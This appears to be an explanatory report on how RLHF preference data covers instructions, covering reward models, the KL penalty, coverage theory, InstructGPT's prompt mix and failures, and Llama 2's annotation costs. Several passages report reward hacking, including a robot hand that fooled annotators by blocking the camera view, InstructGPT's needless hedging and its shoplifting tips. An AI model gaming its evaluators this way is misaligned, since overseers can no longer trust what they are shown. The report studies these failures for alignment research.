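# Which Instructions Human Preference Training Covers Poorly

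## How models are trained on human preferences, and what coverage means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. A developer pays annotators to read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict those choices, and the developer then trains the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. The method suits qualities such as tact or clarity, which most readers recognise easily but few could define well enough to program.

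Annotators can compare responses to only a small sample of the requests users will later make. The trained model has to extrapolate from that sample to handle the rest, and coverage is how well the sample supports that extrapolation.

### From a text predictor to an assistant

Training starts from a pretrained model, a network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Such a model continues a text rather than answering a question. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares how two models responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, gave George W. Bush's name and continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later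 stages of training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

The first of those later stages is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects example answers to prompts and trains the model to reproduce them token by token. This teaches the model the question-and-answer form, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the usual training loss does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from minor ones, such as picking a slightly different synonym.

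The developer samples two or more answers to a prompt, from the fine-tuned model and often from other sources too, and an annotator marks the better one. The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, which is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs one number for each pair of prompt and answer.

In the last stage, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to a set of prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Annotators don't read these answers during training, so the reward model's scores replace their judgments, even for answers unlike any they compared. A developer can then collect new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and repeat the cycle, as Stiennon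 and colleagues did.

### From video games to chat assistants

The current form of the method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better behaviour. They gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did, and a reward function learned from their choices scored the rest. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, without a hand-written reward.

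Researchers at OpenAI began applying the idea to language models in 2019, and Stiennon and colleagues gave the first thorough demonstration a year later, in work on summarisation. They collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size with supervised training alone. In 2022, OpenAI used the same method to train InstructGPT on general instructions, and later that year it said it had used the same methods for ChatGPT.

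By 2023 RLHF was "the default industry alignment technique", according to *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a forum post that summarises a long survey of the method's flaws. Newer methods compare their results with RLHF's because it was the default and because most of them replace only one part of it, such as the annotators or the learned reward. Lambert describes RLHF today as one component of a longer process that also includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

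### The arithmetic of a preference

To turn choices into scores, the reward model relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that annotators will choose A 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%.

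The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the annotator's actual choice. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the loss is −log(0.73), or about 0.31, when the annotator chose A, and about 1.31 when the annotator chose B. A reward model that gave both responses in every pair the same score would have a loss of about 0.69 on each comparison. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average loss over all comparisons.

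The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Since each comparison concerns a single prompt, the data do not determine how scores on one prompt compare with scores on another. The formula also assumes each answer has a single underlying score and treats disagreement among annotators as noise around it. Disagreement is common even in carefully managed projects. In the summarisation project, annotators agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

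### Reward minus a penalty

The policy does not simply chase the highest score. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) for the probability under the starting model. Training then maximises the average, over prompts and over the policy's own answers, of

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

The penalty is called the KL penalty because the average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to write an answer, the logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the answer's score falls by 0.3.

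Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from settling on a single way of answering and to keep its answers close to those in the reward model's training data. They also trained a series of policies against one reward model, weakening the penalty each time, and had annotators compare the resulting summaries with the reference ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Further optimisation made them worse than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries that the reward model scored higher tended to be the ones people liked less. This is called reward hacking, where the measured reward rises while the quality it was meant to measure falls.

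Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, has no separate reward model. It scores an answer by dividing the policy's probability of writing it by the starting model's, taking the logarithm, and multiplying by β. It then puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy on the stored comparisons, without sampling new answers.

### Four ways coverage can fail

Good coverage requires comparisons that represent the prompts and answers the reward model will be used on, and the judgements in those comparisons must be trustworthy. Coverage can fail at four points, each of which needs a different remedy.

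The preference data may lack a type of prompt. Stiennon and colleagues kept only Reddit posts from forums a general reader could follow, and only those with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Their comparisons included no news articles, yet the larger of their two main reward models agreed with annotators on news summaries 66.5% of the time, almost as often as annotators agreed with one another (66.9%). So a missing type of prompt does not necessarily do harm. But summarizing news is similar to summarizing Reddit posts, so the result is weak evidence about prompts that differ more from the training data.

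Coverage can also be poor when the prompts are familiar but the policy's answers have changed since the comparisons were collected. Christiano and colleagues ran a version of their experiment using only comparisons from the beginning of training, when the agent still played badly. On the game Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley indefinitely. The game had not changed, but the early clips contained too little of the play that a better agent would later produce, and the learned reward captured only part of the goal. They concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

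A third failure occurs when annotators see the right prompt and the right answer but cannot tell whether the answer is good. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Annotators saw only a flat image, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. The survey also cites an experiment in which people checking model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. Collecting more comparisons from the same annotators would reinforce such mistakes.

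Finally, one overall score does not record what was wrong with an answer. An annotator who rejects an answer for breaking a word limit leaves the same record as one who rejects it for a false statement, so the reward model must infer the reason from other examples and may infer it wrongly. Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to make small edits that improved summaries. When the edits also made the summary shorter, human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time because it had learned to favor length as well as quality. A choice between two answers also does not record how much better one is. Casper and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which annotators always value answer type A at 1. Type B is worth 10, but annotators notice its merit only 40% of the time and otherwise value it at 0. They value B at 4 on average,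 yet A wins 60% of the comparisons.

Collecting more data of the same kind fixes these problems only slowly. In the summarisation project, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, even on prompts and answers like those it had trained on.

### The coverage coefficient

Theorists measure the first two failures with a single number. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) defines it for answers as the largest value, over all prompts and answers, of the policy's probability of an answer divided by that answer's probability in the data. Using the probability of the prompt and answer together gives the coverage coefficient, C.

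Its use is to carry an error from one setting to another. The average reward error under the policy is a sum over all cases, each weighted by how often the policy meets it. Each of those weights is at most C times the corresponding weight in the preference data. Replacing the weights therefore gives

average reward error under the policy ≤ C × average reward error on the data.

If a style of answer grows from 1% of the preference data to 20% of the policy's output, the ratio is 20. If the reward model's average error on the data was 0.05, the bound then guarantees only that its average error under the policy is at most 1.0, which is already the largest possible error when rewards range from 0 to 1.

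The bound is a worst case, and the actual error can be far below it. If the reward model errs equally on every style, its average error stays at 0.05. If it is completely wrong about the rare style, with an error of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, that style accounts for only 0.01 of the original 0.05. Once the style reaches 20% of the output, the average error rises to about 0.23, provided nothing else about the mix has changed. A developer who checks only the average error on the old data can't distinguish these two cases. If the policy produces something that never occurred in the data, the ratio is infinite and the bound puts no limit on the error.

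A KL penalty may not keep C small. Song and colleagues showed that a policy can stay within a fixed KL distance of its starting point while the largest ratio grows exponentially. If the comparisons came from the starting model, raising one style from 1% to 20% of the output gives a ratio of 20 and a KL divergence of about 0.43. Raising another kind of answer from one in a million to one in a hundred gives a ratio of 10,000 but a KL divergence of only about 0.08. The penalty measures an average, so rare answers contribute little to it until the policy produces them often.

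The KL penalty still gives RLHF an advantage over DPO. RLHF computes the penalty on answers the policy is currently writing, so the penalty reflects any drift towards unfamiliar ones. The DPO loss uses only the answers in the dataset, so probability can build up on answers outside it. Song and colleagues proved that DPO is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the data cover every policy it might become, while RLHF needs coverage only of policies within a given KL distance of the starting policy. When they added to DPO a KL penalty measured on newly generated, unlabelled answers, it beat plain DPO on the Reddit summarisation task. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) considers it hard to expect enough coverage from any fixed dataset once models reach the state of the art.

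### What the theory of 2026 adds

Much of the earlier theory treated coverage as fixed. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how it changes during training. If each round of comparisons is large enough and uses answers from the latest policy, each update brings the policy closer to the target, and its next answers cover the target better. The number of comparisons needed then grows with the logarithm of the inverse of the allowed error. If the learner uses only answers from the starting model, the number grows in the worst case with the square of that inverse. Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore doubles the comparisons needed with fresh answers, but multiplies them by a hundred in the worst case with answers from the starting model.

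The proof assumes feedback that follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and a simple, linear family of policies, so the ratio does not predict the outcome of a real training run, though it does agree with the Pong result. In practice, developers fix their datasets in advance because human feedback is slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues note that the usual substitute, repeated labelling by one AI annotator, can lead to overfitting.

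Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, replace the largest ratio with the square root of the mean squared ratio over the data. They call this an amplification factor, and it multiplies the reward model's root-mean-square error. For the style that went from 1% to 20%, the factor is about 2.2, compared with a maximum ratio of 20. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an average error of 0.05, the root-mean-square error is between 0.05 and 0.22, so the new bound is between 0.11 and 0.48, which is much more informative than the earlier bound of 1.0.

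They also split the factor into one part for prompts and one for answers, which is more useful for this report. Releasing a model in a language that annotators rarely worked in raises the prompt part, even if the policy has not changed. Training longer against the same reward model raises the answer part, even if users send exactly the prompts that annotators saw. The prompt part calls for different prompts, and the answer part calls for new answers to the existing ones. Neither part measures annotators' misjudgements or the reasons a single score leaves out, because the theory assumes the preferences are sound and deals only with where they came from.

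*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) derives guarantees in which the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times the data. The strictest version requires the data to cover all the features the reward depends on, a condition that, according to the paper, real training often fails to meet. The paper therefore bounds how far the trained policy falls short of the best one instead.

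Even so, developers rarely measure C. Doing so would require knowing the probability of each answer under whatever mixture of models and writers supplied the comparisons, and taking a maximum over every text the policy could write. The bound also depends on the reward model's error against the true reward, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge is typically not observable from pairwise choices. Developers can instead track proxies, such as the KL divergence from the starting model or the disagreement among several reward models trained on the same data. The KL divergence has the limitation just described. Christiano and colleagues used disagreement to choose which clips to show people, and in some tasks it worked worse than choosing at random.

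### Which problems more data could fix

Casper and colleagues sort the known problems of RLHF by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. They call a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if a full solution would need a method that is no longer RLHF. They class ten problems as fundamental.

Four of these problems concern feedback. People cannot evaluate difficult tasks well, and they can be misled into approving bad answers. There is also a tradeoff between the cost of feedback and its quality, and another between how much feedback conveys and how quickly people can give it. Four more problems concern the reward model. A single reward function represents even one person's values poorly, and it represents the values of a diverse society less well still. A reward model can also generalise wrongly from correctly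 labelled data, and optimising hard against an imperfect one leads to reward hacking. The remaining two problems concern the policy, which may behave badly in deployment even if every reward in training was correct, and which may have an incentive to seek power.

The survey's classification makes two of the four coverage failures fundamental problems, namely annotators who cannot judge an answer and a single score that omits its reasons. The shift in the policy's answers is tractable because a developer can collect new comparisons periodically, though the survey warns that errors become hard to correct once the policy has stopped producing varied answers. Missing prompts are partly tractable and partly fundamental. A developer can sample a more suitable set, but the budget is finite, and comparisons used for one neglected type of instruction are not available for another. The survey calls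 its distinction soft, and the labels are the reasoned judgement of its 32 authors, not proven results.

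## InstructGPT: what forty annotators covered and what they left out

InstructGPT extended RLHF from a single task, summarising Reddit posts, to almost anything a customer might type. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from OpenAI's pretrained GPT-3 and trained versions with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. The paper is useful here because its appendices count the training prompts by type and describe the people who judged the answers. It also makes the best early argument that coverage need not be complete, because the model followed some instructions of kinds that annotators had hardly seen.

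### Where the prompts came from

Most of the prompts came from the Playground, a web page where OpenAI's customers could try its models. The researchers removed near-duplicates and personal information, and took at most 200 prompts from each user. They left out requests from customers' finished products because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground. For most of the project, customers got access through a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees, so the sample was biased towards the company's existing contacts.

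People seldom sent instructions to plain GPT-3, so annotators had to write the first ones. They wrote most of the roughly 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning. Customers wrote about 80% of the 33,000 prompts for the reward model and all of the 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

For each reward-model prompt, an annotator ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so each prompt supplied between 6 and 36. These comparisons overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they processed all the comparisons for a prompt together instead. Ranking more answers covers more of the possible answers to a prompt without adding new prompts.

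Annotators sorted the customers' prompts into ten uses. The examples below paraphrase prompts that the researchers wrote to resemble real ones.

| Use | Share of prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a short story about a bear at the beach |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Say who built the Statue of Liberty |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | List five ways to regain enthusiasm for a career |
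| Chat | 8.4% | Continue a conversation as a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Make a formal text more light-hearted |
| Summarisation | 4.2% | Summarise a text for a young schoolchild |
| Classification | 3.5% | Rate the sarcasm of a text from 1 to 10 |
| Other | 3.5% | An unfinished phrase with no clear request |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Give the moral of a supplied story |
| Extraction | 1.9% | Pull the place names out of an article |

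A category's share in this table does not by itself show how well it was covered. A few hundred examples may well be enough for pulling place names out of an article, because the results are easy to judge. A large category can still cover some questions poorly, since open question answering would include both a question about the Statue of Liberty and one about drug doses.

Other labels on the prompts are more informative, although the researchers changed them during the project and did not apply every label to every prompt. An explicit constraint other than a safety constraint appeared in 26.3% of the reward model's training prompts, and 1.1% asked for a moral judgement. Only 0.4% contained an explicit safety constraint, which would be about 130 prompts out of 33,000. A language classifier marked 96% of the whole dataset as English, but the researchers said the true figure might be 99% or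 more because the classifier made mistakes. If at least 99% were English, no more than about 1,100 of the roughly 110,000 prompts were spread across at least 20 other languages, including Spanish, Swahili and Tibetan.

### The annotators

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. A screening test measured how well candidates recognised sensitive content, ranked answers as the researchers did and responded to delicate prompts. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%). Annotators agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, about the same rate as the researchers in the earlier summarisation project, who had a much narrower task.

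The researchers generally told annotators to skip any evaluation they lacked the expertise to make, though some annotators used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they did not speak. Skipping keeps wrong guesses from misleading the reward model, but it also removes the prompts on which a plausible wrong answer is hardest to detect. The gaps are therefore not random, and collecting more judgements from the same team would not fill them.

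The researchers asked annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Annotators therefore graded the finished model by a different standard from the one used to train its reward model.

### How much the training improved

Annotators preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prefix of worked examples. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT invented information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

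InstructGPT also obeyed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did. But Ouyang and colleagues plot this measure on a scale that ends at 50%, so even the better models probably satisfied constraints in no more than about half of the answers counted.

The paper's best evidence that the choice of prompts matters is a comparison with two public training collections, FLAN and T0. Both consist of standard language tasks, such as classification, each with an instruction attached. The researchers fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection. Annotators preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

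Those figures mix the effect of the data with the effect of reinforcement learning, which only InstructGPT had. The researchers' supervised baseline is a fairer comparison because, like FLAN and T0, it learned only from example answers, in its case to about 13,000 prompts. The FLAN model beat it 29.8% of the time and the T0 model 26.8%. Ouyang and colleagues point out that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Training on a million examples of less relevant instructions therefore worked less well than training on 13,000 closer to what customers wanted, at least on test prompts from the same kinds of customers.

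### A test of new annotators

InstructGPT might have learned only the tastes of its 40 annotators. To check, the researchers divided the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the comparisons from four groups at a time, and tested them on the group left out. The reward models predicted the choices of annotators in the left-out group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for annotators in the groups they were trained on. The difference is small, and the higher figure is about how often two annotators agree with each other. In a second experiment, new annotators who had supplied no training data and taken no screening test preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original team did.

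Both experiments changed the annotators but not the kinds of prompt. OpenAI hired the new annotators through the same companies and took the prompts from the same sources. If none of the five groups had compared answers to questions with false premises, all the reward models would have shared that gap, and their accuracy on the held-out group would not have revealed it. The final test set came from customers absent from the training data, so it tested new users, but with a similar mix of requests.

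A test of new instruction types would hold out some types of prompts rather than some annotators. For example, the researchers could have trained a reward model without the extraction prompts and then measured its accuracy on them. The paper reports no such experiment.

### The failures the researchers named

When the researchers asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it said there were many theories and offered several. They suspected that few training prompts contained a false premise and that the model generalised poorly to such prompts. In their guidelines for the final evaluation, they told annotators that a good answer to the question of why Hillary Clinton went to jail, for example, would refute the premise. But a guideline can shape a reward model only through prompts it applies to, and the training set had few with false premises.

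The researchers suspected a different cause for excessive hedging. They had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows, and they thought the reward model had learned to favor hedged answers in general. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, for example, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers expected that adversarial data collection, in which people look for prompts that make the model fail, could greatly reduce both problems.

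Performance also fell when an instruction combined several explicit constraints, as in "list 10 movies made in the 1930's set in France", or set a single difficult one, such as an exact number of sentences. The researchers did not offer a cause. A shortage of constrained prompts is unlikely to explain it, since more than a quarter of the reward model's prompts had at least one constraint. Prompts with several constraints may have been much rarer, but the labels do not show how many each prompt contained. The single score may also have contributed, since it does not show which constraint a response broke. Or GPT-3 may have lacked the ability to follow such instructions. The paper's evidence cannot distinguish between these explanations, which is one reason later researchers built benchmarks specifically for constraints.

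OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022) reports that some customers found InstructGPT much less creative than the pretrained models, a difference the company had not noticed from public benchmarks. It also acknowledges that the model sometimes failed to follow even simple instructions.

### Harmful answers were too rare to compare

Annotators also marked answers that contained sexual or violent content, insulted a protected group or encouraged abuse. Such answers were so rare on customers' prompts that the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the models. OpenAI's announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), describes the rates as equally low for both. Both models may have been safe, or the sample may have contained too few requests likely to draw out a harmful answer.

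A targeted test supports the second reading. The researchers drew 5,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset, making sure that highly toxic openings were well represented. An automatic tool scored the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 1. With an instruction to be polite and respectful, the largest InstructGPT scored 0.196 and GPT-3 scored 0.233. With an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT scored 0.400 and GPT-3 scored 0.285. Training had made the model follow both instructions more closely, which helped when the instruction was to be polite but was dangerous when it was to be offensive. This danger had not appeared in the ordinary sample of customers' prompts.

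Adding more risky prompts would not have fixed this unless annotators also changed what they rewarded. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave practical tips, while GPT-3 only listed similar questions. Ouyang and colleagues attribute InstructGPT's answer to having prioritized helpfulness during training. They left refusals for later work, partly because a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests.

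### Code and languages that annotators rarely saw

InstructGPT could do some things that its annotators had barely covered. Code and languages other than English made up a tiny share of the training data. Yet the researchers found that the largest model reliably answered questions about code and could follow instructions in other languages, though it often replied in English. GPT-3 could do these tasks too, but it needed more careful prompting.

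The evidence for this is a set of examples. The researchers chose prompts that illustrated the behaviour, though they did not pick the best answers, and they did not count successes and failures. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one in French, while GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments. When asked for the same story in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote almost entirely in English but kept calling the frog "groda". Only the French prompt explicitly asked for a story in its own language, so the two results are not directly comparable. In one code example, InstructGPT fluently explained the purpose of a list in a short program, but the researchers note that the explanation was not quite correct.

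The paper did measure one task that involves another language, translation from French to English. RLHF lowered the largest GPT-3's score from 38.9 to 24.2 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches the wording of a reference translation. Part of the drop may reflect a change of style, since BLEU also penalises good translations that use different words. Scores on reading-comprehension tests fell as well. The researchers recovered much of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning stage, which raised the translation score to 34.3. They adopted this version as the final InstructGPT.

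In tests on the smallest model, a KL penalty 100 times stronger than usual did not recover the losses in reading comprehension. This is probably because training computes the penalty on answers to customers' prompts, so the penalty does not directly measure changes in how the model handles other tasks.

The choice of examples still matters, because no developer can pay people to supervise every task. If languages that made up 1% of the preference data supplied half of a product's prompts, the coverage bound would allow an average error up to about 50 times the error on the preference data. The French story suggests that the real error can be far lower, but one story can't show how much lower or for which languages.

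### Later measurements across languages

*Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models* (2024) later quantified part of this claim, using models that had supervised fine-tuning on English instructions only and then received prompts in other languages. The models could give helpful answers in the right language if the English dataset was large enough and the developers chose the training settings with other languages in mind. Their main weakness was factual accuracy. A fluent answer in the right language can therefore still be factually wrong, and a few sample stories would not expose this.

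A reward model's judgements can also carry over to other languages. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) used a reward model trained only on English preferences but built on a multilingual pretrained model. On a benchmark covering 23 languages, it picked the better of two answers 88.2% of the time. They then had two multilingual models write 64 answers to each prompt in each language, paired a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one from each set, and trained the models on these pairs with DPO. On structured tests such as reading comprehension, the larger model matched or beat its pre-DPO score in six of seven languages, and the smaller one did so in four of seven. Most of the gains were about a point or less.

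On open-ended prompts, a judge model preferred the trained versions in all seven languages, with win rates between 53.8% and 66.3%. A second judge gave narrower margins and rated the smaller model slightly worse than before training in Danish and English. No human speakers of these languages checked the results, so a mistake shared by the reward model and the judges could have gone unnoticed.

Averages can also hide large differences between instructions. *Imperative Interference* (2026) reports a small study that measured how well four models obeyed 22 instructions in English, Mandarin, French and Spanish. Three of the four did best in English, but Mistral, a French-trained model, did worst in English and best in Mandarin. Haiku, a small Anthropic model, always obeyed the English version of an instruction about delegating complex analysis, but scored only 0.22 out of 1 on the Spanish version.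 Some differences came from the translations themselves. Haiku's score on another instruction rose from 0.50 to 1.00 in the Mandarin version, which put the word "prefer" in bold. The study does not show that a lack of preference data caused these differences, but it does show that a model's success on one instruction in a language is weak evidence that it will obey another in the same language.

### Why following instructions carries over

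In its announcement of InstructGPT, OpenAI suggests that the results were good because the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. On this view, the model had already learned French and program code in pretraining, although both were rare in the annotators' work. An English-trained reward model also worked with a multilingual base model, which fits this explanation.

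*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) supports it more directly. Models trained only on example answers, without the matching instructions, still learned to follow instructions. So did models trained on narrow material such as poetry, and when asked for a recipe, they did not respond with a poem. The general habit of answering the request carried over easily to other kinds of request, but the specific behaviour in the training examples did not. The paper therefore warns developers not to assume that a trained behaviour will appear on inputs unlike the training data.

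That distinction helps to explain InstructGPT's mixed record. The model could write a French story by doing what the user asked, using language skills from pretraining. But the few relevant examples did not teach it to depart from the request and challenge the user when asked about eating socks. Whether refusals would spread to unfamiliar kinds of harmful request remained untested, because the annotators had not been rewarding refusals.

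## Llama 2 and its successors: what preference data costs

The year after InstructGPT, Meta bought preference data on a larger scale, and its annotators did favour safe answers to dangerous requests. It collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches to train Llama 2-Chat, the chat version of its Llama 2 language models. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the size of every batch and describes how Meta chose and checked its annotators. From these details, we can work out what a developer pays for and why the same money buys much less coverage for some types of instruction than for others.

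### How Meta collected the comparisons

An annotator wrote a prompt, then chose the better of two answers. These came from two variants of the model, sampled with different amounts of randomness to make the answers more varied. The annotator also marked the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (a label that also covered "unsure").

Meta had annotators compare pairs of answers rather than rank longer lists, mainly because pairs let it collect a wider range of prompts. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had used longer rankings, which covered more answers to each prompt. But Meta's annotators made up their prompts, and the company used none of its users' data, so the comparisons covered what annotators thought to ask, which may differ from what users ask.

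Annotators worked on helpfulness and safety separately, under different guidelines. For safety, Meta instructed them to concentrate on adversarial prompts, which are designed to draw out a bad answer. Even so, only 18% of the safety comparisons paired a safe answer with an unsafe one. Both answers were safe in 47% and unsafe in the other 35%. Meta trained a separate reward model for each goal, because a single model would have had to learn both how to help and when to refuse.

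The strength ratings let the reward model learn how much better the winner was. Touvron and colleagues used them to subtract a margin, m, from the score gap in the training loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

In one version, the margin m was 3 when one answer was significantly better and 0 when it was negligibly better. The reward model had to score a significantly better answer 3 points above the other to get a loss of 0.69, the same loss that equal scores gave when the difference was negligible. The margin raised accuracy on pairs with a significantly better answer from 79.1% to 80.7%, but average accuracy over all pairs rose only from 62.5% to 62.9%.

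### Why each new model needed new comparisons

Meta trained five versions of Llama 2's chat model with RLHF. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly once the chat model's answers shift, so before each new round of training Meta had annotators compare answers from the latest versions. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, Lambert names this need for fresh answers as one of the two main challenges of preference data, along with the cost and complexity of collecting it.

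The work also became harder. A conversation and one of its answers averaged 547 tokens in the first batch and 1,008 in the last. Meta had asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to complex ones, and by the later batches both answers were often good. Annotators rated a sharply rising share of pairs "negligibly better or unsure", and these pairs were harder to learn from. Meta's final helpfulness reward model matched the annotators' choice on 54.7% of them, little better than chance, compared with 80.7% of pairs in which one answer was significantly better. The model's accuracy still improved with more data and had not levelled off by the end of the project.

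Training only on the latest version's answers could also narrow what the next version learned. Meta trained version 3 only on high-scoring answers from version 2, and version 3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta then trained later versions on the best answers from all earlier versions, which largely solved the problem without new human labels.

### What goes into the bill

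Candidate annotators had to pass four tests before they could work on Llama 2. The first took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading and writing style. The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing answers, and candidates had to match Meta's criteria on 80%. In the third, they graded and ranked answers, and passed if they agreed with Meta's team on more than 26 of 31 questions. In the fourth, they wrote answers to at least six prompts, and Meta's staff assessed the answers by hand. Once the work began, content managers reviewed the annotations, corrected small faults and sent back annotations with larger ones, along with comments.

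A developer has to pay many of these costs again for each new kind of annotator. A new test and a new set of guidelines add almost nothing to the price of each comparison when the developer collects a million ordinary ones, but for a thousand comparisons of tax advice, they might cost more than the comparisons themselves.

Repeat labels are a further cost. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that most of InstructGPT's comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, "for cost reasons", and that several labels per comparison would have helped them find the prompts on which people disagree. If each annotator independently picks the better answer 80% of the time, a majority of three will be right about 90% of the time, so tripling the cost roughly halves the errors. Extra labels don't correct errors that annotators share, such as overlooking a dangerous drug interaction.

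Meta paid for three judgements per item in its human evaluations. Annotators' agreement on helpfulness ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, depending on which models they were comparing, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. Their agreement on the safety of Llama 2-Chat's answers averaged 0.92. That figure is high partly because those answers were rarely unsafe, since annotators agreed less about models that broke the safety rules more often.

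Fine-tuning takes little computing compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues measure computing in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day's work by a machine performing a million billion operations a second. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For the largest InstructGPT, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 (0.13% of that figure) and reinforcement learning took 60 (1.6%). These figures exclude the annotators' work, but the researchers say that data collection and computing together cost only a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3.

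Running the reward model during training adds computation. Llama 2 used two reward models, both with almost the same architecture as the chat models. One step of PPO on the 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds, and a run lasted 200 to 400 steps, or roughly 18 to 37 hours. An answer about medicine takes no more computation to score than an answer of the same length about holidays, but the two differ in how much of an annotator's time they take.

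### An illustrative budget

This example uses assumed pay and times to show the arithmetic. A general annotator earns $20 an hour and spends five minutes on a comparison. A physician earns $150 an hour and needs fifteen minutes, because the answers contain claims to check.

| | General annotator | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one comparison | $1.67 | $37.50 |
| Cost with three annotators | $5.00 | $112.50 |
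| Comparisons for $100,000, one annotator each | 60,000 | 2,667 |

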